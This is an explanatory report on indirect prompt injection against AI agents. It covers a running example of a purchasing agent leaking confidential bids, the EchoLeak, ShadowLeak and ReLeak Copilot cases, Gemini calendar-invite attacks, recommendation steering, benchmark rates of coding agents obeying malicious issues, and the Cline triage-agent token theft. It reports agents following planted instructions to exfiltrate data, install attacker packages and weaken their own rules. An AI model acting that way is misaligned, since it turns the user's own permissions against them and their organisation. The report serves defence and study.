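# How routine human work steps set off attacks on AI agents

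## How can an ordinary work step set off an attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools that let it, for example, read mail, edit files or run commands. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only return text for a person to act on, an agent can send the mail or change the file itself. Companies now connect agents to inboxes, ticket queues and software projects, where outsiders can leave text that can sometimes make an agent act against the person it works for. In many such attacks, the text does nothing until someone takes an ordinary step at work, such as asking for a summary, assigning a ticket or clicking approve.

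### What an agent reads

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes the parts of these systems: a language model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. The organisation also grants the agent privileges, meaning permissions to act on particular accounts and machines. Anthropic defines agents more briefly as "models using tools in a loop", a definition Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan quote in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*.

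Software runs the model in a loop. It first passes the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a message. The software then opens the message, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. After a few rounds, most of the text may come from neither the developer nor the user, and the user has usually seen little of it.

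User requests and tool output reach the model as one stream of text. Developers tag each part by its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to treat tool output as information rather than orders. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these tags determine the role a model assigns to text. They built classifiers, called role probes, that estimate this role from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags so that they would pick up only the tags. When they ran the probes on text whose tag and style disagreed, style outweighed the tag, and text that read like a user's request registered mostly as user text even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and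 70% where they measured the most. Probes need access to a model's internals, so there is less evidence for closed commercial models.

In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database engine to treat a form entry as a command. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model has no place for such a barrier. The model doesn't handle instructions and data separately; it only predicts the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Filters, special training and clearer marking all lower an attacker's chances, but David C thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever prevent prompt injection completely. Fortune (2025) reported that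 OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported, and in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This progress probably hasn't ended the problem. In 2025 work cited by Ye and colleagues, human testers broke earlier models almost every time, even though those models had near-perfect benchmark scores. A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can write to thousands of inboxes at almost no cost. Companies can't solve the problem by keeping untrusted text away from their agents, since a mail agent, for example, has to open mail from outside. The essay in Schneier on Security points out that agents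 must take in untrusted sources to be useful.

### From planting to effect

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first most people assumed the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack in which someone else plants instructions in untrusted content to change what an agent does. Untrusted content is any text an agent reads whose author has no right to instruct it, such as a stranger's email, a web page, a bug report or a comment in downloaded code. The researchers showed that the attack worked on real products, including code-completion engines and Bing's chat service, and on their own test applications. The US standards agency NIST calls it "agent hijacking" when the planted instructions make an agent take harmful actions.

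The attack has four stages: planting, waiting, a triggering step and an effect. The triggering step is the ordinary human action after which an agent reads or acts on the planted text. Suppose Dana, who buys furniture for a company, has asked three suppliers for quotations. Her agent can read the purchasing mailbox, open the folder of confidential bids and send mail from her account. One dishonest bidder adds text aimed at the agent to its quotation, which sits in the mailbox for a week with no effect. On Monday, Dana asks the agent to compare the three bids. The agent opens the quotations, writes a decent comparison, and also emails the two rival prices to the dishonest bidder.

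OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar case, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The planted text arrived in an email that looked like office correspondence. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new-employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. That figure covers one email and one request, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general, but the case does show that a sensible request can set one off. The request was also broad, which seems to matter. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users that asking an agent to review their mail and take whatever action is needed gives hidden text more room to mislead the model than a specific request does.

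Planted text can also affect an agent after it has finished with the document that contained it. Many agents keep a memory between tasks, and the text can be stored there as a standing rule. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes tests in which such a rule took effect only when the user later asked for something routine, like creating a calendar event or editing a document. The later request contained nothing malicious, so a person or filter that examined only that request would have found nothing to object to.

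### What the person supplies

Dana unknowingly gave the dishonest bidder three things, and the most obvious was the timing of the attack. The bidder had no connection to the company's systems on Monday morning. It did not know when anyone would open the quotation, and did not need to, because Dana's request led the agent to read the text.

Dana also gave the agent her permissions, so it could open the folder of bids, which the bidder could not. OpenAI describes the danger as a combination of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here, the source was the quotation, and the sink was the ability to send mail from an account that could see the other bids.

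The action can also appear to be one that someone responsible wanted. The message with the rival prices went out from Dana's account during a task she had started, and the company's records will show that. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

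Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story about the computer company Tymshare. The company had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records, even though the user had no permission to do so.

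Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority apart. He proposed attaching each permission to a particular job, so that the compiler would write debugging output only with the user's rights. The problem is worse for an agent, because the compiler could at least identify which file name came from the user. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do, since they can't rule out the confusion. He cites a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Dana would find the full rule awkward, because comparing bids means reading an outsider's text next to confidential ones. Switching off outgoing mail during the comparison would disrupt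 her work much less, and it would have stopped this attack.

### How this differs from phishing

In phishing, an attacker writes to a person and tries to get them to do something foolish, such as typing a password into a fake page. OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing, with the attacker trying to trick an AI instead of a person. The comparison fits the attacker's methods, but the person's role is different.

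*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people worked alongside compromised agents and only 8.6% noticed the attacks. The paper describes a shift from suspicion to delegation. People have reason to ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but when they have given a job to an agent, they ask whether it is done. The deception is also indirect, since the attacker first manipulates the agent, whose output then reaches a person who trusts it.

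Most advice against phishing is about what not to do, and it wouldn't have helped Dana much. She didn't click a strange link or give anyone her password. Comparing bids is her job, and she did it correctly. She may never have opened the quotation herself, because the agent was there to read it for her. A rule against letting the agent read documents from outsiders would effectively stop her from using it for purchasing.

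In practice, attackers mix the two methods. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda found emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant. A recipient who isn't fooled by the part written for people may still pass the message to an assistant, for instance by asking it to summarize the morning's mail.

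### Three cases

How much a person could have done about an attack depends on what kind of step, if any, the person took.

Sometimes an agent starts without any human step. Designers can set conditions that make it act, such as the arrival of an email. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate calls these conditions "triggers". By 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already listed automated spam detection among the ways planted text could reach a model. Suppose Dana's company has set up the agent to read and file every quotation as it comes in. The dishonest bidder sends its quotation at two in the morning, and the agent leaks the rival prices before anyone is at work. Dana's permissions still make the leak possible, but the bidder now chooses when it happens. A warning on her screen could not help because nobody is there to read it.

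In the version told earlier, Dana asked for a comparison, an ordinary step that no one meant as a check. Nobody had asked her whether the quotation was safe or whether the agent should send mail, but the software treated her request as sufficient reason for everything that followed. Some products do not even confirm that a person took the step. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a browser assistant that accepted a click as the user's wish without checking that the click was real.

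The remaining case is a checkpoint, a point where work stops until a person approves it. Suppose the agent must ask Dana before it sends any mail. It reads the quotation, prepares the message with the rival prices, and stops. Dana can now end the attack by refusing. Whether she does will depend a good deal on what the request shows her. If it shows the recipient and the full message, she has a fair chance of noticing that the agent is about to send out two competitors' prices. If it shows only that the agent is asking to write to a supplier, she could reasonably approve it, because purchasing officers write to suppliers all day. Her approval would then make the leak look more authorised than it would have without the checkpoint.

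A single attack can involve more than one of these situations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, study proactive agents, which decide from context when to help instead of waiting for each instruction. In their setting, an outsider controls only the text about its own product, and the user makes the final decision. No human step starts such an attack, but it succeeds only if the user says yes at the end. Dana's company could similarly let its agent read every quotation overnight and hold all outgoing mail for her approval. On Monday morning, she would find the message the dishonest bidder wanted sent in a queue with the rest.

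## What happens when an assistant reads email, documents and invitations for someone?

Dana chose the documents her agent read, but office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini often choose for the user. When the user asks a question, the software searches their mail, files and calendar for anything that might help answer it. The results can include a message from an outsider, even one the user has never opened.

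### How a question brings in an outsider's message

A language model's training doesn't cover a particular company's orders or meetings. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the usual remedy, called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches for material related to the user's question and adds what it finds to the text it passes to the model.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant when the new office chairs will arrive. The search finds the supplier's confirmation, a delivery note and an email about chairs from a company she has never dealt with. The search selects documents by relevance, so it includes the unknown company's email. The model receives all three documents together and can mistake a command in that email for one from Dana.

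The assistant's search covers Dana's whole mailbox, including messages she hasn't opened, so the usual advice to leave suspicious messages unopened doesn't protect her from the stranger's email. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes a victim who "unintentionally references" malicious content in a request. That phrase overstates Dana's part, since she only mentioned her chairs.

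Her question also puts the planted text next to things worth stealing, such as her company's prices and delivery addresses.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker had no account at the victim's company and couldn't query Copilot, but could email an employee. The employee later used Copilot for ordinary work. Reddy and Gujral give the examples of summarizing recent emails and searching for information about a project. Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material, and its answer caused the employee's software to send some of that material to the attacker. The employee would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image.

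Copilot could read the employee's mail and every file the employee had permission to open, so the attack could reach all of it. Microsoft had three defences, and each had a gap. The classifier that screens incoming text missed the email, which read like a normal business request to a person. The filter that removes outside links from answers missed some kinds of link. The third defence limited which sites Copilot's window could contact, but the approved sites included a Microsoft service that passed the data on.

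Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. In its advisory of 11 June, which appears in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything and marked the flaw as not exploited. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. The term is fair in that EchoLeak worked on a product thousands of businesses used, but the only known attacks were the researchers' own.

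Microsoft rated the attack's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records list the attack as needing no user interaction, although nothing leaks until the employee asks Copilot a question. Security researchers call such attacks "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent.

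Another company's product had the same weakness. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature leak data from a user's connected Gmail inbox. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no publicly known victims.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Attacks on an assistant can do more than leak data. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested what an outsider could do to users of Gemini's web app, its phone app and Google Assistant. The attacker sent a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document, and the user then asked the assistant about their meetings, mail or files. The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, using only their own accounts. In some, the assistant gave offensive or false answers or deleted calendar events. In others, it turned on a boiler, opened the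 windows of a flat, started a video call that showed the user, or sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website.

Several of these attacks needed a second step from the user, which could be as small as thanking the assistant for its answer, and few people would think of that as a security decision.

The researchers adapted a car security standard to rate the risks. They rated each attack's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the user had to do. A frequent request, such as asking for recent emails, scored 2 for user involvement. They then used a table to combine impact and likelihood into a rating. Four risks were critical: video streaming, opening the windows, stealing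 emails, and a worm that could spread from one mailbox to another. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. The researchers report that 73% were high or worse, although their list of ratings gives ten out of 14, or 71%.

They also estimated, but did not test, how far a set of defences would reduce the risks, and rated none of the remaining risks above medium. They assumed that with these defences in place, an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced AI skills, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. On that assumption, the six likelihood scores average 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and turn all six medium risks into high ones.

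Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In June, Google replied that it had strengthened user confirmations for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and added classifiers to detect planted instructions. It said it had deployed these defences to all users before the researchers published. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video in Google's own products.

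### What changed in 2026

Researchers kept finding leaks in Copilot. In January 2026, Microsoft patched one called Reprompt in the consumer version, and in June it disclosed another, SearchLeak, in the search feature for businesses. Both required the victim to click a link, The Next Web reported, so they were closer to phishing than EchoLeak was. Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rated the flaw critical, reported no exploitation and again told customers they didn't need to do anything. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another leak, patched in August.

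The most important case came in December, because it needed no such click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs. As in EchoLeak, an outsider sent an email and the user later asked Copilot for something ordinary. The victim didn't have to open the message, click a link or approve a permission (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). Microsoft issued fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). These were researchers' demonstrations, and Cato knows of no real attacks, although the headline of Fadilpašić's article, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), calls ReLeak a "campaign".

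All three ReLeak attacks began in the same way but differed in how the data got out. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak had evidently neither blocked every way out for the data nor stopped planted text from reaching and influencing the model. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team behind ReLeak had exposed EchoLeak, a similar flaw, a year earlier. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made". That seems fair about this one product, though we can't tell from three successful attacks how many others Microsoft's defences stopped.

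*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google now collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of each one. Google uses the variants to retrain its classifiers and to train Gemini to ignore planted instructions. A central set of rules controls when Gemini must ask the user, which links it may show and which tools it may use one after another. Engineers can change these rules quickly, without waiting for a new model. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is.

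### When the attack is a recommendation

In the cases so far, the user had no say in the leak or the open window. An outsider can also target decisions the user does make, by influencing what the assistant recommends.

Ordinary companies already try this. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some businesses put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When a person clicks for a summary, the button also sends the assistant an instruction meant to stay in its memory and make it favour that business in later answers. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts like this from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant's later advice changed, but they are evidence of real use, which is missing for EchoLeak and ReLeak.

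In October 2026 experiments with proactive agents, Wang and colleagues measured how such steering could affect the final decision. The provider that planted the text couldn't see the user's private information or change the facts about any product. The 144 test cases combined 24 kinds of task, two user profiles and three levels of product quality. In each case, the agent could recommend one of three options, and the user could accept or refuse. GPT-5 played the agent, and six language models took turns as the user.

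The planted text raised acceptance of the provider's product in every combination of user model and agent system. Averaged over the six simulated users, the results were:

| Agent system | Accepted with neutral text | Accepted with planted text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The attack worked best when the agent connected the product to the user's circumstances. Suppose Dana's notes mention a colleague with back pain and a move at the end of March. A chair maker knows neither fact, but its text can lead her agent to look for reasons that fit her circumstances. The agent then recommends the chair for its lumbar support and quick delivery. Both claims may be true, and Dana has good reason to find them persuasive, but she doesn't know that the agent chose the chair before it looked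 for reasons.

This personal connection made the simulated user much more likely to accept the product. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the user accepted in 43.8% of cases when the text only promoted the product and in 79.9% when it also connected the product to the user's needs. When the text instead added offers of follow-up help, the agent recommended the product in 97.9% of cases, but the user accepted in only 34.0%. Similarly, in a separate test on 43 saved proposals, making a proposal about twice as long raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while a shorter proposal that correctly matched the user's needs reached 90.7%. The simulated users rejected every proposal with the wrong configuration, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

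The 77-point gain in PARE probably overstates the effect of dishonest steering. The assistant almost never tied the product to the user's private information when the text was neutral, but did so nearly every time when the text was planted. Part of the gain may therefore come from personalization alone. In ProPerSim, where the assistant already used such information without any attack, the gain was less than half as large. Users accepted weaker products less often than good ones, but still accepted them in some cases. Every product met the user's basic requirements, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can get users to accept a plainly unsuitable one.

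The researchers also tried longer conversations, in which the user could object and the assistant could answer. Across 25 tasks, such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work, full approval rose from two cases to six. The sample is small, and no real people took part in any of these experiments. Real buyers might be more suspicious than a language model, or busier.

### What each defence leaves uncovered

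Companies can screen what comes in, limit what an answer may send out, and ask the user before data leaves.

Screening removes planted instructions before they can affect the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that Gemini's classifiers check retrieved emails and files when a user asks about them. Depending on what they find, the system blocks the whole answer, leaves out the unsafe material or lets everything through. When a defence acts, the user can get a notice explaining why. Screening is difficult because honest business mail is also full of instructions, such as "Please send me the revised figures by Friday." The EchoLeak email got through because it looked normal too. Attackers can also adjust their text after each failure. SecurityWeek reported that these adaptive attacks did better against Gemini 2.0's defences in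 16 out of 24 cases. In response, Google trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks.

A company could go further and block the assistant from reading all outside mail. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. Blocking outside mail would protect Dana's prices, but her assistant couldn't then tell her when the chairs will arrive, because the supplier's confirmation also came from outside.

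Limits on outgoing data don't depend on recognising the attack, which is a big advantage. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, so Google could say two days after EchoLeak became public that the attack's route didn't apply to Gemini. But the limits have to cover every route data can leave by, and the ReLeak researchers found three that Microsoft had missed. AIAIAI.FYI notes that one documented block on outgoing traffic failed. A customer can't easily make up for such gaps with its own monitoring. In ShadowLeak, the data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and office network might have shown no trace of it. Limits on outgoing data also don't prevent harm that involves no leak, such as an assistant opening a window or giving a slanted recommendation.

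Asking the user for confirmation can prevent some of that harm. Gemini, for example, can ask before it deletes a calendar event, which gives the user a chance to stop an action they never requested. But the software asks only about steps its designers thought were risky. In EchoLeak, Copilot appeared to be only answering a question, so there was no obvious moment to ask. Some products also let users turn off these confirmations. Constantin reported that the flaw in Claude for Chrome, the browser assistant that accepted forged clicks, rose from high to critical severity once a user switched on "Act without asking". The assistant could then read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar silently.

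Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button before some actions, but only as a last resort. They left it out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack, and most users aren't security experts. Even an expert would have trouble spotting a steered recommendation. If Dana's agent asks whether it should order the chairs, the request can show the right product, the right price and true reasons for buying it. She would need to know why the agent picked that chair over the other two, which a confirmation box doesn't normally show.

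## What happens when a ticket or bug report is assigned to an agent?

A coding agent, which is an AI agent that writes and changes software, often receives an outsider's message as its task, whereas a mail assistant reads such a message as material for some other task.

### From bug report to task

Software teams track bugs to fix and features to add in a shared list called an issue tracker. Each entry, called an issue or a ticket, has a title, a description and a thread of comments. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, anyone with an account can open an issue in a public project. Maintainers want this because the people who run into bugs are mostly strangers to them. Only people with "write access", usually the maintainers, can change the code. Maintainers also decide who works on which issue.

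Suppose Marek maintains a free program that prints address labels. A stranger reports that names with accents come out garbled and explains how to reproduce the fault. Marek follows the steps, sees the garbled names and assigns the issue to his coding agent. The agent reads the thread, downloads the project, runs the program, edits the code and proposes a fix. It does all this with permissions that the project has granted it and that the stranger doesn't have.

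Assigning the issue is the triggering step, and it also makes the stranger's text part of the agent's task. The furniture quotations that Dana's agent opened weren't supposed to tell it what to do, so a well-trained model could follow a fairly clear rule and ignore any instructions in them. Marek's agent can't follow that rule, because a bug report has to include instructions such as which version to install or which file to open, and the agent needs them to reproduce the bug. It has to work out which of the stranger's instructions belong to the job, even though Marek has assigned it the whole issue.

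In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in which an outsider filed an issue, a maintainer assigned it to GitHub's Copilot agent, and Copilot proposed a change containing a backdoor.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, distinguish a project's issues from its README, the introductory page that its maintainers write. A malicious README harms visitors, whose agents read it. Outsiders write issues, and the maintainers' own agents read them. Those agents commonly hold an access token, a digital key to the project, and some can also run commands on a machine that stores other secrets.

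### How often agents comply

Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, measured how often coding agents carry out harmful requests in an issue. They turned six genuine issues from two open-source Python projects into 696 malicious variants. The variants differed in the harmful request and where it appeared, such as in the issue itself, a comment, a PDF or a linked website. They tested every variant on six combinations of agent and model, making 4,176 runs in total.

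The agent carried out the harmful request in 2,776 runs, or 66.5%. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a summary of the paper, breaks the results down by type of request:

| What the planted text asked the agent to do | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Install a software package chosen by the attacker | 96.6% |
| Weaken the rules that govern the agent | 84.7% |
| Leave behind a script that would run again later | 59.8% |
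| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

The order makes sense if agents judge a request by how ordinary it looks. Developers often install packages, and a bug report that names a missing package is usually right, but few bug reports call for overloading the machine.

Whether an agent complied depended much more on the model than on the product around it. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complied in 84.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, also complied in 41.1% of runs. Vaughan lists two models for each of the three products, but the published averages only add up if Claude Code ran only Sonnet, OpenAI's Codex Desktop ran GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and Cursor ran all three. On that reading, GPT-5.4 complied in about 74% of runs.

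The models were also almost entirely responsible for stopping the attack in the 1,400 runs where it failed. According to Vaughan, the model openly refused in 82.9% of these runs, and in the other 17.1% it gave the text little weight because of where it came from. The products' own restrictions and approval settings stopped none of the attacks. The researchers also marked outside text as data before the model read it, but this didn't prevent the harmful actions either.

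These percentages are less solid than 4,176 runs would suggest. Vaughan reports that moving the planted text, changing its language or altering its capitals made no difference, and that five of the six delivery formats had the same success rate, 72.2%. Many of the variants were therefore near-repeats. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* adds that the researchers used a single instruction from the developer and particular versions of each product. The study also predates models such as GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence that a sensible assignment could set off an attack on widely used products in mid-2026, but a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed today.

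The same request can be much safer when the planted material is in the project's files rather than in the issue. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on projects whose files an attacker had tampered with. Attacks succeeded in 8.6% of runs when the user asked for a bug fix and 14.8% when the user asked for work on a feature, the lowest rates of any request in the study. According to the paper, fixing a bug involves selective reading and editing, so the agent is less likely to run the tampered files. The two studies used different attacks, so the location of the text can't explain the whole gap between 8.6% and 74%. Still, a gap would make sense if agents give more weight to text in the issue they were told to fix than to text they come across along the way.

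### The Cline incident

In both the demonstration and the benchmark, someone gave the agent the issue. In early 2026, an attacker reached a real company's agent without that step.

Cline makes a coding agent of the same name. Developers can add it to their code editor or install a command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025, the company set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to triage, or sort, incoming GitHub issues. It started whenever someone opened an issue. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the settings let any GitHub user trigger this agent and let the agent run commands. The issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions.

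The triage agent had few formal permissions. It could read the code, which was already public, and write on issues. But it shared temporary storage with the automated process that published Cline's nightly test version, and that process held the company's publishing credentials. An outsider who took control of the agent could use the shared storage to get those credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes testing it on a copy of the project, where the agent followed his planted instructions every time. He reported it to Cline on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage agent within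 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had apparently used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on 28 January with planted instructions in the title, then closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error". Khan's test copy had been publicly visible, and Bargury thinks the attacker probably found the method there. If so, Cline's weeks of silence gave a stranger time to find and use a flaw the company already knew about.

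Cline also made a mistake when it replaced its credentials on 9 February, deleting the wrong npm token and leaving the exposed one active. It checked its work on an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline answered on 11 February that it had revoked all of them and found no unauthorised releases.

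At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that the user hadn't asked for. Cline later told Khan he had been right about the credentials and that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

The flaw, the surviving token and the unauthorised release are all confirmed, but the link between them is a little less certain. Before the release, Khan wrote that someone seemed to have tampered with Cline's nightly process, and that the triage agent was the most obvious way in, though not a proven one. Bargury, who had the recovered issue as evidence, attributes the theft to it with high confidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes this more cautiously, as something an unknown actor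 "reportedly" did.

### How long it lasted and how far it spread

Accounts of the duration differ by a few minutes because they use different events as the end point. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the security advisory, says that Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30. The duration was 7 hours and 57 minutes to the first event and 8 hours and 4 minutes to the second, or about eight hours in both cases.

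The number of victims is harder to establish. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from another site's blog, but the passage it quotes from that blog refers to approximately 4,000 downloads, not machines. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, also counts downloads. One machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems download packages with no developer present. The incident database cites around 90,000 downloads of Cline in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The 4,000 downloads therefore look like ordinary traffic for that period, and the number of affected machines is unknown but probably below 4,000.

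People also disagreed about how serious the incident was. The advisory rates its severity as low, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also considers the overall impact low. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked, and its editor extensions were unaffected. Bargury objects that the severity was "as high as it gets". Both views are reasonable, since the low ratings describe what the package did, while Bargury is considering what the attacker could have done with that token, such as publishing malware instead of OpenClaw. Bargury still thinks the evidence fits a security researcher showing off a flaw better than a criminal campaign.

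### Nobody assigned the issue

No maintainer at Cline assigned the planted issue. The outsider chose when the agent started, as in the version of Dana's story where the agent files quotations overnight, so the danger remained without the human step. The lack of that step also let the attacker practise, and Bargury's timeline shows the same account opening and closing several more test issues by 31 January. If a maintainer had needed to assign each one, the attacker would have had to get every attempt past a person, and some maintainers might have questioned why a bug report's title contained instructions to install something.

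Human steps did matter later in the attack. Developers who installed or updated Cline that morning set off the last stage on their own machines, though they had every reason to think this was safe. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases, which "helped reduce exposure". But that approval applied only to the company's normal release process. The attacker used the stolen token to publish directly to npm, so nobody was asked to approve the release.

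An automatic check by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, which monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier versions had come from Cline's automated process with a signed record of their origin, while this one came from an ordinary user account without one. Cline still took more than seven hours to replace it.

### Attempts on other projects

Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for similar attacks hidden in text that the site doesn't display to people but that agents receive in full. They covered 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments, mostly from 2026, and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agents for triage, review or automated testing. One in five named the targeted agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project first.

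One of the 43 was in an issue that someone opened in July 2026 on Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Maintainers saw an ordinary complaint about a crash. The issue also contained text, not displayed on the page, telling the agent that looks for duplicate issues to expose its access token.

These were real attempts, but the count doesn't show how many worked. It also leaves out planted text that people can see, like the title of the Cline issue, so the true number of attempts is higher. To estimate how dangerous the 43 were, Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. That is far below the benchmark's 66.5%, perhaps because a request to expose a token looks more suspicious than one to install a package, although the models also differed.

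Other reports describe similar risks outside GitHub issues. A June 2026 report uses the term "agentjacking" for attacks on coding agents through fake bug reports, and a July finding concerns Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for planning work and hosting code.

### Limiting who starts the agent, what it reads and what it can reach

The simplest defense is to restrict who can start an agent. According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, only people with write access can assign work to its Copilot coding agent. Cline's triage agent had a similar setting, but the company had configured it to let anyone start the agent. A stricter setting would have prevented the attack through the issue title. It wouldn't protect Marek, because he has write access and assigns the stranger's issue to the agent himself.

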